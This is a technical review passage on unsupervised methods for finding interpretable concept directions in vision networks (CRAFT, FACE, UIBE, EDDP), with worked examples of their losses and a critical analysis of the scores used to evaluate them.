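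CRAFT takes the images that the network assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, and cuts them into crops. It averages each crop's activations over all positions and applies NMF to extract 25 concepts per class. Because of the averaging, grass counts as the same concept whether it is at the top or bottom of a crop. If a concept looks muddled, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorises their activations from an earlier layer, on the reasoning that late layers merge whatever belongs to one class and the parts may still be separate earlier in the network.

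To estimate importance, CRAFT multiplies the concept amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the class score *Y*. The importance of concept *i* is its *total Sobol index*,

*S*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | all other multipliers)] / Var(*Y*)

This is the share of the variation in *Y* that remains, on average, when only the amount of concept *i* can change. On a ResNet50V2, deleting concepts in order of this share lowered the class score faster than following the order from an older, gradient-based measure. The advantage may not hold over every other measure. In the penultimate layer, the score is a plain sum of concept contributions, and the dictionary-learning comparison includes a proof that four other importance measures are optimal there, including removing one concept at a time.

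The human tests of CRAFT measured whether its explanations help people predict the network's answers. Participants studied images with the network's answers and an explanation, then guessed the network's answers on new images. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who saw no explanations.

| Task | CRAFT | Best heatmap method | Clustering of image segments |
|---|---|---|---|
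| Husky or wolf, with a biased classifier | 1.53 | 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Kinds of leaves | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The husky result is strong, but the leaf result is barely better than that of heatmaps, which mark the pixels that influenced a decision. On the foxes, where the task was to understand the network's failures, none of the explanations improved people's performance.

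In a separate experiment, 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people looked for the odd one out among five crops. With CRAFT's concepts, the experts succeeded 70% of the time and the non-experts 61%. With the finer concepts from earlier layers, these rates were 75% and 67%, but only the non-experts' improvement was statistically significant. Fel and colleagues also report that repeated runs varied little, although NMF is not guaranteed to have a unique solution. These fidelity tests all used ResNet50V2, so they do not show whether the results hold for other architectures.

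Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, build the classifier into the factorisation itself. Their method minimises

½‖**A** − **UV**ᵀ‖² + λ · KL(*h*(**A**) ‖ *h*(**UV**ᵀ))

with **U** and **V** non-negative. Here *h* stands for the predicted class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities from the rebuilt activations depart from the original ones. A small error in the activations can cause a large error in the prediction if it lies in a direction to which the classifier is sensitive. In one class of train photographs, all of which the network had classified correctly, only 40% were still correct after reconstruction with CRAFT. With FACE, all of them were.

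The tests covered ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2 on three datasets. The deletion score is higher when accuracy falls faster as the most important concepts are removed. On ImageNet, it rose from 0.75 with CRAFT to 0.89 with FACE on ResNet-34, and from 0.65 to 0.88 on MobileNetV2. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits tested on four attributes such as grey hair, the gains were only 0.03 and 0.06, respectively. FACE improved on CRAFT in both architectures, but it trains on the network's predictions, which gives it an advantage in tests of those predictions.

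The setting λ transfers less well between datasets. On ImageNet and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, a value of 10⁻⁵ worked well and values above about 1,000 made the concepts much less faithful. On CelebA, faithfulness kept improving up to about 10⁵. Bhusal and colleagues attribute this to CelebA's small number of classes and say that λ needs tuning for each dataset. The results were less sensitive to the number of concepts, with little gain beyond 25 on ImageNet and COCO.

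FACE's concepts can differ from the ones people would expect. For rabbits, CRAFT ranks the head first, while FACE ranks the fur on the body first. The FACE paper includes no human study, so it is unknown whether people find such concepts as easy to recognise as CRAFT's.

### One class at a time

Zhang and colleagues, CRAFT and FACE all fit a separate set of directions for each class. This works well for explaining why the network called a picture a rabbit, since a reader has to look at only a couple of dozen concepts, but it does not give a basis for the layer. With 25 concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, CRAFT would produce 25,000 directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Many would probably be near-copies, because the same grass appears behind dogs, cows and golf balls.

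Directions fitted to one class also may not work as concept detectors outside it. A direction that separates ears from everything else in rabbit photographs may respond just as strongly to the sail of a boat, because the fit included no boats. Graziani and colleagues take an intermediate approach, with one SVD for all classes and a separate ranking for each.

Whether the activations come from one class or from all classes also affects which constraint makes sense. Fel and colleagues note that deep layers cluster images of the same class, so orthogonal directions may fit badly within a class but be useful for studying all classes at once.

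Because of this difference, Doumanoglou and colleagues did not compare their whole-layer method directly with the published class-by-class methods. Instead, they fitted plain PCA and NMF to the whole layer as baselines. When PCA keeps all its components, its directions are a rotation of the neuron axes, chosen only by variance.

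## Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction, a rotation learned from sparsity

UIBE rotates the neuron axes of a whole layer, as PCA does when all components are kept. It chooses the rotation so that as few concept detectors as possible fire on each patch, whereas PCA chooses it by variance.

### Few concepts per patch

Doumanoglou and colleagues first suppose that a layer already has an interpretable basis, with accurate detectors for car, plane, sky, red and white. On a patch from a photograph of a red car, only the car and red detectors fire. Car, plane and sky exclude one another, as do red and white, so at most one detector in each group can fire. With hundreds of detectors, nearly all would be inactive on any one patch. The researchers reverse this reasoning in UIBE, searching for directions and thresholds that produce sparse outputs in the hope that the resulting detectors will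 match concepts.

Accurate detectors of mutually exclusive concepts give sparse answers, but so would detectors that each fired on some arbitrary clump of patches. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't show that a detector has found a concept. The method narrows the possible solutions by requiring each detector to be a single flat boundary in the feature space and all the directions to be perpendicular. Broden's labels are used only afterwards, to check whether the solution matches concepts people can name.

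A rotation can make the detector outputs sparser without changing the embeddings. For example, suppose a layer has two channels, a patch has the embedding (3, 3), and each detector fires when its projection exceeds 2. On the neuron axes both projections are 3, so both detectors fire. If the axes turn by 45 degrees, the projections become about 4.2 and 0, and only one detector fires. UIBE adjusts the rotation by gradient descent so that only one detector fires for as many patches as possible.

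Other researchers had trained networks from scratch with a penalty that makes each patch activate few channels. UIBE instead measures how sparse each patch's activations are in an ordinary network when they are expressed in a suitable basis.

### One threshold for all detectors

With 512 detectors, the smooth detector rule *y*ᵢ = σ((**w**ᵢ · **x** − *b*ᵢ)/*M*ᵢ), in which a detector fires when its output exceeds 0.5, would require 512 thresholds and 512 values of *M*. Doumanoglou and colleagues avoid that by standardising each projection over the patches:

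*z*ᵢ = (**w**ᵢ · **x** − *μ*ᵢ)/*s*ᵢ

Here *μ*ᵢ is the average projection and *s*ᵢ its standard deviation. All projections are now on the same scale, so every detector can share one threshold *b* and one *M*, with *y*ᵢ = σ((*z*ᵢ − *b*)/*M*). After training, undoing the standardisation gives each detector its own threshold *b*ᵢ = *μ*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ*b* and its own *M*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ*M*. UIBE learns only *b*, *M* and the rotation, which has 130,816 independent angles in 512 dimensions.

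Standardisation partly compensates for using a common threshold on concepts that differ in frequency, such as sky, which fills many more patches than lamps do. Suppose a projection has one value on patches with the concept and a lower value on patches without it. If the concept occurs in a share *p* of the patches, the projection's standardised value on those patches is √((1 − *p*)/*p*), which is 2 for a concept in 20% of patches and about 10 for a concept in 1%. On the remaining patches the values are −0.5 and −0.1, so in both cases a threshold of 1 separates patches with the concept from those without it.

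Real projections are noisier, but a detector with a positive *b* can still fire on at most 1/(1 + *b*²) of the patches, which is half of them for *b* = 1. The standardisation therefore makes it hard for a detector to fire everywhere. In EDDP, the 2025 successor, Doumanoglou and colleagues drop the standardisation and add a separate loss that penalises detectors for firing on too many patches.

UIBE learns its threshold, so a detector can fire on more than the 0.5% of positions that Network Dissection allows. In principle, it can therefore cover a large concept such as sky.

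### Keeping the axes perpendicular

The directions must satisfy **w**ᵢ · **w**ᵢ = 1 and **w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ = 0 for every pair. UIBE can learn fewer directions than the layer has channels and treat the remaining dimensions as an uninterpreted residual. In all the 2023 experiments, though, it learned as many directions as there were channels, so the result was a full rotation.

An ordinary gradient step would move each vector separately, and they would stop being perpendicular at once. Doumanoglou and colleagues prevent this with a technique from Lezcano-Casado's *Trivializations for Gradient-Based Optimization on Manifolds* (2019), which rewrites a constrained problem in terms of numbers that can take any value. For a rotation, these numbers fill a matrix **A** whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is always minus the entry in row *j* and column *i*. The rotation is the matrix exponential

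exp(**A**) = **1** + **A** + **A**²/2 + **A**³/6 + …

where **1** is the identity matrix. The transpose of exp(**A**) is exp(−**A**), which is also its inverse, so the columns are perpendicular unit vectors whatever **A** contains. In two dimensions **A** has one free number, the angle of rotation. If all its entries are zero, the axes stay where they are.

Standard optimisers then work without modification. However, *Fast and accurate optimization on the orthogonal manifold without retraction* (2021) notes that the exponential can make a simple function harder to minimise and takes time to compute. On a laptop processor, computing it took 100 milliseconds for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and 800 milliseconds for a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix. This step is therefore much slower for ResNet50, which has 2,048 channels, than for ResNet18, which has 512.

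### Sparse answers and confident answers

To measure sparsity, Doumanoglou and colleagues divide the detector outputs for a patch by their sum, *q*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ/Σⱼ*y*ⱼ, and take the entropy of the result:

*H* = −Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ

The entropy is 0 when one detector accounts for the whole sum and reaches its maximum of log₂ *n* (9 bits for 512 detectors) when all *n* detectors have the same output. The *sparsity loss* is the average entropy over all patches.

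Suppose four detectors have the outputs 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. These add up to 1, so dividing by the sum changes nothing, and the entropy is

0.9 × 0.152 + 0.05 × 4.322 + 0.03 × 5.059 + 0.02 × 5.644 ≈ 0.62 bits

Multiplying all four outputs by 0.35 reduces the largest to 0.315, so no detector fires. But the entropy is still 0.62 bits, because the factor cancels in the division. A search guided by the sparsity loss alone could therefore end with detectors that never fire.

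The *maximum activation loss* closes this loophole by taking the logarithm of the raw outputs, −Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log₂ *y*ᵢ, again averaged over patches. It is 0.62 for the original outputs. Scaling them by 0.35 adds log₂(1/0.35) ≈ 1.51, raising the loss to 2.13. The loss equals *H* − log₂ Σᵢ*y*ᵢ, so for a given *H* it falls when the total output rises.

The table shows both losses for several patterns. The last column combines them using the weights from the 2023 experiments, 2 for sparsity and 5 for maximum activation.

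| Outputs of four detectors | Sparsity loss | Maximum activation loss | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 4.3 |
| The same, scaled by 0.35 | 0.62 | 2.13 | 11.9 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum activation loss can't do the job alone, because it is 0 even when every detector fires on every patch.

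The last two rows show a mismatch between the method and its motivation. In the red car example, two detectors should fire, one for the object and one for the colour, but the sparsity loss is lowest when exactly one detector fires per patch. One direction for red cars can therefore give a lower loss than separate directions for "car" and "red". This bias disfavours separate directions for colours and materials, which nearly always occur with some object. The bias is limited, though, since at these weights two fully confident detectors give a lower loss than one confident detector accompanied by three weak responses.

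In a real layer, the weak responses add up. If one of 512 detectors outputs 1 and each of the others outputs 0.01, the entropy is 8.2 bits out of a possible 9. To get a low sparsity loss, almost all outputs must be far below 0.01.

### Idle detectors

Both losses so far are 0 if one detector fires on every patch and the other 511 never do. The *inactive classifier loss* is there to prevent this. It sets a minimum share of patches *ν* for each detector and penalises any shortfall in proportion. If *a*ᵢ is the average of *y*ᵢ^γ over all patches, the loss is the average over the detectors of

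max(0, *ν* − *a*ᵢ)/*ν*

The exponent γ is 2.5, which discounts uncertain outputs. An output of 0.9 counts as 0.77 of a patch, but an output of 0.5 counts as only 0.18. The loss is 1 when no detector responds to anything and 0 when all of them reach the minimum average activity. For example, if the minimum is 20% and four detectors have average activities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 0%, their penalties are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the loss is the mean, 0.375. In the 2023 ablations, bases learned without this loss did clearly worse than the neurons on one of the two interpretability scores.

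The minimum share of patches each detector must cover is *ν* = τ/*n*, where τ is a setting for the total share to divide among the *n* detectors. With τ = 0.7 and 512 detectors, each has to cover about 0.14% of the patches. Many concepts are rarer than that. The average kind of scene accounts for only 0.06% of Broden's images, so a detector for it would have to fire on other things too or incur a penalty. A variant sorts the detectors into groups with different minimums, since some concepts are more common than others.

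The same τ also sets a different minimum in layers of different widths. At 0.7, the minimum is 0.27% of patches for the 256 channels of AlexNet and 0.07% for the 1,024 channels of GoogLeNet. Reusing τ on a wider layer therefore allows more specialised detectors, which may or may not suit the concepts in that layer.

### Wide margins

The remaining way to lower the losses without finding better directions is to make the sigmoid steeper by shrinking *M*. Take a patch whose projection is 0.1 standard deviations above the threshold. With *M* = 1, the detector's output is 0.52, which correctly reflects the uncertainty. With *M* = 0.01, it is 0.99995. If *M* could shrink freely, nearly every output would be close to 0 or 1, even if the threshold split a dense cluster of similar patches.

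The *maximum margin loss* is 1/*M*, so it grows as the sigmoid gets steeper. With a large *M*, answers can be confident only if few patches lie near the threshold. The idea comes from support vector machines, classifiers that place their boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. Doumanoglou and colleagues varied the weight of this loss but never set it to zero, so the case for including it rests on reasoning rather than an experiment.

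The margin loss also conflicts with the others, because sparse and confident answers are easier to get with a small *M*. In their 2025 paper, Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge these conflicts and say that a weighted sum of such losses needs careful tuning for each architecture and dataset. This is a reason not to reuse UIBE's settings on a new network without checking them. Their 2024 follow-up to UIBE, Concept Basis Extraction, still searches for a basis without labels but adds a classification loss.

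### Must the directions be perpendicular?

The 2023 paper's case for perpendicular directions depends on how concepts relate, and it starts with independent concepts such as "car" and "red". Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that if the two detectors' directions are less than 90 degrees apart, some patches that count as cars will inevitably also count as red, and if they are more than 90 degrees apart, some will inevitably count as not red. They conclude that a basis whose directions are not perpendicular cannot be interpretable for independent concepts.

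This assumes that a car shifts the embedding along the direction the car detector uses, which may not be true. Suppose a car shifts the embedding by (1, 0) and the color red shifts it by (0.5, 0.87), a direction 60 degrees away.

| Detector direction | Response to car | Response to red |
|---|---|---|
| (0.87, −0.5) | 0.87 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.87 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two detectors are 120 degrees apart and read the two concepts without interference. The third is perpendicular to the second but responds to both red and cars. In general, two projections are uncorrelated when **w**₁ᵀ**Cw**₂ = 0, where **C** is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. For every perpendicular pair to meet this condition, the embeddings would have to vary equally in all directions, and then PCA could not single out any direction. So the argument holds only where the concepts' shifts are perpendicular.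 EDDP later gave each concept separate directions for reading and writing, and dropped the perpendicularity constraint.

The case for orthogonal directions is better when concepts are mutually exclusive. A patch that shows a tree doesn't show a car, so one might expect the two directions to be more than 90 degrees apart. Doumanoglou and colleagues asked how far apart many directions can be at once. This is the Tammes problem of placing points on a sphere so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. The name comes from Tammes's 1930 study of the openings on pollen grains. Doumanoglou and colleagues used gradient descent to approximate solutions for various numbers of directions, never more than the number of dimensions. With more than 64 directions, all the angles were close to 90 degrees.

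A short calculation confirms this. The sum of *n* unit vectors has a squared length of *n* plus the dot products of all *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. A squared length can't be negative, so the average dot product is at least −1/(*n* − 1), and the smallest angle is at most arccos(−1/(*n* − 1)). That gives 120 degrees for 3 directions, 90.9 for 64 and 90.1 for 512. In a large group of exclusive concepts, such as the objects in Broden, perpendicular directions are thus almost as far apart as possible. Directions for the 11 colours, a much smaller group, could be 95.7 degrees apart. But thresholds can separate exclusive concepts without an obtuse angle between their directions, so requiring perpendicular directions does little harm here.

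Doumanoglou and colleagues concede that the method doesn't handle positively correlated concepts, such as "car" and "wheel". A patch that shows a car's wheel also shows part of a car, so its embedding should extend along both concept directions, which suggests that the angle between them is below 90 degrees. The sparsity loss also penalizes such pairs, since two detectors firing together on a wheel patch give at least 1 bit of entropy. UIBE might then learn one detector for wheels and another for the rest of the car, and the second would cover only part of the regions labeled "car" in Broden. Parts like wheels and doors exclude one another, so a basis of parts would still satisfy the orthogonality constraint.

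Doumanoglou and colleagues checked the argument against real networks by measuring the angles between 660 object and part directions. They had learned these directions from labels with Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which does not constrain the angles.

| Network | Average angle | Standard deviation | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 85.7° | 3.8° | 45.5° | 99.5° |
| VGG16 | 88.2° | 2.8° | 57.7° | 100.0° |

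They interpret the average angles as support for an orthogonal basis. However, random directions in 512 dimensions also average 90 degrees apart, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 degrees, so we would expect angles near 90 from almost any set of directions.

The 660 directions form about 217,000 pairs. Among that many random pairs, an angle below 77 degrees would be very unlikely, but the smallest angles here are 45.5 and 57.7 degrees. Each network therefore has at least one pair of concepts whose directions a perpendicular basis can't reproduce.

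Requiring the directions to be perpendicular may still be useful in practice, because it forces them to spread out over the whole space. When Doumanoglou and colleagues removed this constraint in 2025, before adding any new losses, both interpretability scores fell on ResNet18 and EfficientNet, although the individual detectors became more precise. This is a better reason for the constraint than the claim that interpretable concepts must have perpendicular directions.

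### Training

The input for the 2023 experiments came from the training part of Broden, with the labels hidden. Doumanoglou and colleagues ran these images through each network and took the activations after the ReLU, from the last layer that still has a spatial grid. They then minimised

2 × sparsity + 5 × maximum activation + 5 × inactive classifier + 0.5 × maximum margin

with the following settings.

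| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam, a standard form of gradient descent |
| Learning rate | 0.001 throughout |
| Passes through the images | 300 |
| Batch size | About 800 to 3,600, depending on GPU memory |
| Number of directions | Equal to the number of channels |
| Starting directions | The neuron axes |
| Starting threshold *b* | 0.5 |
| Starting *M* | 4 |

The maximum activation loss has a higher weight than the sparsity loss because sparse answers are useless if no detector fires. Doumanoglou and colleagues chose the other weights by intuition and used the same four for every network, except in the ablations. They didn't search systematically for better values because that would have taken too much computing power. The same weights can still balance the losses differently across networks, because the sparsity loss can be larger in a wider layer. The maximum entropy is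 8 bits for AlexNet's 256 channels and 10 bits for GoogLeNet's 1,024.

At the start of training, the sigmoid is so gradual that the detectors hardly discriminate. A patch with an average projection on every axis gets an output of about 0.47 from every detector, which puts its entropy at the maximum. Training has to sharpen the sigmoid and rotate the axes at the same time.

UIBE starts from the neuron basis, which is already more interpretable than random axes, and modifies it. None of the 2023 runs started from a random rotation, so they can show that training improves on the neurons, but not that sparsity would lead to an equally good basis from another starting point. If the result depends on the starting point, UIBE may work less well on a network whose neurons are hard to interpret, which is where a new basis would help most.

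## How the interpretability of a basis is scored

Doumanoglou and colleagues label UIBE's directions with Broden to check whether the directions match concepts that people can name. They then combine the detectors' IoU values into two scores for the whole basis, S1 and S2. Most comparisons of these bases' interpretability use these two scores.

### Two ways of adding up IoU

The labelling follows Network Dissection but adds one safeguard. Each detector gets its name from Broden's training images, and its IoU for that name is measured on separate validation images. A name that matched by chance on the training images therefore gets a low IoU on the validation images.

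Network Dissection counts the detectors with an IoU above 0.04. To avoid choosing a cut-off, Doumanoglou and colleagues let it run from 0 to 1 and measure the area under the resulting curve. If φᵢ is the IoU of detector *i*, and **1**[·] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, the first score is

S1 = ∫₀¹ Σᵢ **1**[φᵢ ≥ ξ] dξ

Detector *i* counts at every cut-off ξ from 0 to φᵢ and at none above that, so it adds an area of exactly φᵢ. The integral is therefore just a sum:

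S1 = Σᵢ φᵢ

S2 counts distinct labels instead of detectors. A label stays in the count until the cut-off passes the IoU of its best detector, which gives

S2 = Σ_c max φᵢ, with the maximum over the detectors labelled *c*

Suppose a basis has two sky detectors, with IoUs of 0.30 and 0.20, and a car detector with an IoU of 0.10.

| Cut-off | Detectors that pass | Distinct labels that pass |
|---|---|---|
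| 0 to 0.10 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Above 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | S1 = 0.60 | S2 = 0.40 |

The sums give the same results, 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 for S1 and 0.30 + 0.10 for S2. S1 and S2 are equal when every direction has a different label, as in a basis learned from labels.

### Width and duplicates

Because S1 is a sum, it grows with the number of directions. In the 2025 experiments by Doumanoglou and colleagues, the 512 neurons of ResNet18 have an S1 of 34.61, and the 2,048 neurons of ResNet50 have an S1 of 90.35. Dividing by the number of neurons gives mean IoUs of 0.068 and 0.044, so ResNet50's neurons match their concepts less well on average, despite the higher total.

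Doumanoglou and colleagues deliberately did not divide S1 by the number of directions, so that they could compare bases of different sizes in absolute terms. The mean IoU, which results from that division, also has a drawback, since adding a useful detector lowers it if that detector's IoU is below average. On ResNet18, going from 384 to 512 directions raises the S1 of EDDP from 41.73 to 52.51 but lowers the mean IoU from 0.109 to 0.103.

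S2 favours wider layers, as does Network Dissection's count of unique detectors, although S2 doesn't grow in proportion to width. S2 also depends on the list of labels. For ResNet50, the researchers used Broden-Action, which adds 210 action labels to Broden's 1,197. So neither raw score can rank architectures. It is safer to compare a learned basis with the neurons of the same layer, using the same number of directions and the same labels.

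Even then, small differences in score mean little. The ResNet18 neurons scored 35.52 on S1 and 18.26 on S2 in the 2024 paper by Doumanoglou and colleagues, and 34.61 and 18.74 a year later. These should be the same neurons, yet S1 fell by 2.6% and S2 rose by 2.6%.

Duplicates affect the two scores differently. A detector that fires on 60 of 100 car patches and on 40 patches without a car has an IoU of 60/140 = 0.43. If it is split into two detectors, each with half of the hits and half of the errors, each has an IoU of 30/120 = 0.25, so S1 rises to 0.50 while S2 falls to 0.25. Splitting a detector into pieces that don't overlap can never lower S1, because the hits add up to the same total and each piece has only some of the errors.

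A basis can reasonably have several directions with the same label. Two "car" detectors, for example, may respond to different kinds of car that people can name but Broden labels only as "car". Doumanoglou and colleagues inspected examples from EDDP and found that detectors with the same label mostly fired on different patches. Such detail raises S1 but not S2, though splitting a concept into arbitrary pieces can raise S1 as well.

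### An impurity score that hardly measures impurity

A detector can match its own label and several others as well. The 2024 paper introduced a third score, S3, to capture this. It uses a table **A** with one row per direction and one column per label, containing the IoU of every detector with every concept. A second table, **P**, contains the ideal values, 1 for a detector's own label and 0 elsewhere. With *n* directions and *C* labels,

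S3 = ‖**P** − **A**‖ / √(*nC*)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Lower is better, and a perfect basis scores 0.

If a basis detects nothing, every entry of **A** is 0, so each row of **P** − **A** contains a single 1 and the squared entries add up to *n*. The score is then √*n*/√(*nC*) = 1/√*C*, which is 0.029 for Broden's 1,197 labels. On ResNet18 and VGG16, the neurons, UIBE and its extension score between 0.0256 and 0.0272, so the best score is only 11% below that of a basis that detects nothing. The scores on ResNet50 are lower still, but the longer list of labels used there also lowers that baseline.

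The score barely responds to impurity either. A detector with an IoU of 0.10 for its own label and 0.05 for another contributes (1 − 0.10)² + 0.05² = 0.8125 to the sum of squares. Removing the unwanted response would lower this contribution by 0.3%. At the IoUs typical of real bases, S3 mostly repeats the information in S1, on a scale that makes every basis look nearly perfect. An improvement in S3 is therefore weak evidence for a method, and the 2025 paper omits the score from its comparison tables.

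### Misses and false alarms

IoU combines two kinds of error that matter differently to someone trying to understand a network. *Precision* is the share of a detector's firings that fall on patches containing its concept. *Recall* is the share of patches containing the concept on which the detector fires. Detectors with very different precision and recall can have the same IoU, as in this example with 100 car patches.

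| Detector | Car patches found | Other patches | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Indiscriminate | 80 | 320 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.19 |

When the first detector fires, there is almost certainly a car, whereas the second is wrong four out of five times it fires. *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, doesn't distinguish them either, so it helps to see both precision and recall.

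In the 2025 tests on five networks, mean recall was between 0.10 and 0.33 for every basis, while mean precision ranged from 0.15 to 0.89. For the neurons and EDDP, recall was much lower than precision throughout, so their low IoUs come mainly from missed patches. A direction labelled "sky", for example, typically detects less than half of the sky. This is consistent with the concern that many concepts are too diverse for one direction to capture.

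### Unequal thresholds

The neurons are scored with Network Dissection's fixed threshold, which keeps the top 0.5% of activations, whereas UIBE and EDDP learn their thresholds. If a concept fills 2% of all pixels and a direction ranks all of those pixels above the rest, the fixed threshold gives an IoU of 0.25, while a 2% threshold gives 1. Part of a learned basis's lead over the neurons could therefore come from better thresholds rather than better directions.

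*Average precision* needs no threshold because it depends only on the order of the patches. It sorts all patches by their projection onto the direction, takes the precision at each patch that contains the concept, and averages these values. If the order is car, car, other, other, car, the precisions at the three cars are 1, 1 and 3/5, and the average precision is 0.87.

A basis can gain much more on S1 than on mean average precision. On VGG16, one variant of EDDP scores 35% higher than the neurons on S1, but its mean average precision is 0.31 against their 0.29. The 2023 and 2024 papers don't report average precision, so their comparisons lack this check.

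The correction is only partial because the label still comes from the IoU at the original threshold. If a neuron responds to horses but its mask fits another concept best, its average precision will be for the wrong concept. The measure also depends on how common a concept is, since ranking the patches at random gives an average precision roughly equal to the concept's share of them. A cleaner test would choose each neuron's threshold to maximise IoU on the training images, then label and score the neuron like the others.

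### How many detectors fire

*Coverage* is the share of patches on which at least one detector fires, and *redundancy* is the average number of detectors that fire on a patch. For example, if one detector fires on each of six patches out of ten, two fire on each of another two, and none fire on the last two, coverage is 8/10 = 0.8 and redundancy is (6 + 4)/10 = 1.

Doumanoglou and colleagues treat high coverage and low redundancy as signs of a good basis, but neither score depends on whether the detectors match concepts. Detectors that divided the feature space into arbitrary clumps, with each patch in exactly one, would have a perfect coverage of 1 and a redundancy of 1. The losses in UIBE and EDDP favour assigning each patch to exactly one detector, so good values mainly confirm that training succeeded.

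The neurons' redundancy follows almost entirely from the threshold rule. If each of 2,048 neurons fires on 0.5% of patches, 10.24 of them fire on an average patch, whatever they detect. The reported values are 10.29 for Inception-v3 and 11.18 for ResNet50. With 512 neurons the same rule gives 2.56, so a wide network looks more redundant than a narrow one simply because it has more neurons.

Redundancy is more useful as a guide to how much of S1 could be due to chance. Suppose a detector fires at random on a share *q* of the patches, and a concept fills a share *p*. Their expected overlap is *pq*, so the expected IoU is about *pq*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*), which is never more than *q*. Redundancy is the sum of *q* over all detectors, so detectors that fired at random would have an S1 no higher than roughly their redundancy.

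This helps to explain an odd result on EfficientNet, where PCA has a higher S1 than EDDP, 48.01 against 40.38. Random detectors could reach 26.71 if they fired as often as PCA's, but only 1.65 if they fired as often as EDDP's. PCA's detectors also cover few concepts, with an S2 of 3.12 against EDDP's 19.12. Only 179 of PCA's 1,280 detectors have an IoU above 0.04, so much of its S1 probably comes from small overlaps that Network Dissection would have excluded.

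The PCA threshold is in doubt. Doumanoglou and colleagues state that each PCA detector fires on the top 20% of projections, so an average of 256 of the 1,280 detectors would fire on each patch. But a redundancy of 26.71 fits a threshold of about 2%.

### Concepts that Broden lacks

As in Network Dissection, a consistent detector scores badly if Broden has no label for its concept, and Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge that this may put unsupervised methods at a disadvantage. They show EfficientNet detectors with IoUs below 0.04 that still appear to respond to one kind of thing, though they judged these by eye. Missing labels also lower the scores of individual neurons, so comparing an unsupervised basis with the neurons is fair unless one contains more unlabelled concepts. Comparing it with a basis learned from Broden's labels is less fair, because every direction in that basis is learned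 for a concept that Broden labels.

The 2025 paper adds a score that requires no concept labels. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, which maps images with similar content to nearby vectors. For each detector, the researchers take the 100 images with its most confident responses, crop them around the detected region and compute the average distance between the crops' vectors. The *CLIP-distance score* is the mean of these averages over all detectors, and lower values mean more uniform crops.

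On VGG16 with 384 directions, NMF and one variant of EDDP have nearly equal precision on Broden, 0.60 and 0.61, but their CLIP distances are 7.44 and 6.88. EDDP's lower distance may mean that it found consistent concepts that Broden lacks. The size of the gap is hard to judge, though, without distances for random crops and for crops that all show one known concept.

The score can also penalise good detectors. A detector for red would select cars, flowers and coats, which probably lie far apart in CLIP's space even if every crop is red. The score also uses only the most confident responses, so it doesn't cover the concept's other patches.

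Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, show how misleading top responses can be. They fitted several kinds of directions to the ImageNet activations of DINOv3, which is a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network. They then searched these directions for matches to the classes of ADE20K, a set of scenes with pixel-level labels. *Purity* is the precision among the 16 patches with the highest values for a feature. The last column gives the share of classes for which the best-matching feature reaches an average precision of 0.3.

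| Method | Reconstruction error | Purity | Classes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.508 | 0.795 | 2.6% |
| PCA | 0.288 | 0.612 | 7.9% |
| NMF with negative values allowed in the directions | 0.298 | 0.696 | 7.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.166 | 0.748 | 26.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder with nested dictionaries | 0.591 | 0.808 | 40.5% |

K-means has purer top patches than the plain sparse autoencoder but finds a tenth as many classes. Reconstruction error is no better a guide to how many classes a method finds, since the nested autoencoder has the highest error and finds the most classes.

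Beattie and colleagues find the best direction for each concept, while S2 gives each direction a single label. Their method lets one direction count for two concepts, so a concept isn't lost when its best detector matches another concept better. They also test the directions on a different image collection from the one they used to fit them. Doumanoglou and colleagues fit and score their bases on separate parts of the same collection, so their scores don't show how well a basis fitted to other images would match Broden's concepts.

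Rare concepts remain difficult under either approach. On photographs of fish with ten labelled body parts, Beattie and colleagues found lower average precision for parts that occupied fewer patches. Some of this difference may come from the measure itself, because average precision depends on how common a concept is.

### Human judges and automated substitutes

None of the three papers on UIBE, its extension and EDDP tests with human participants whether the patches on which a detector fires have a recognisable theme. Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that their scores already include human judgement, because people produced Broden's annotations and CLIP learned to link images with human language. But the annotators only marked which pixels show a given thing, and never saw the patches on which the detectors fire.

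*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) provides a dataset of human judgements of how interpretable individual units are, covering several models and several ways of illustrating what a unit responds to. One purpose of the dataset is to train automated measures that predict these judgements. Two simple predictors failed, as units were not meaningfully easier to interpret when their activations were sparser or when they were concentrated in one spot of the image.

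The second result doesn't contradict UIBE. UIBE limits how many detectors fire on one patch, and a unit can be sparse even when the layer as a whole is not.

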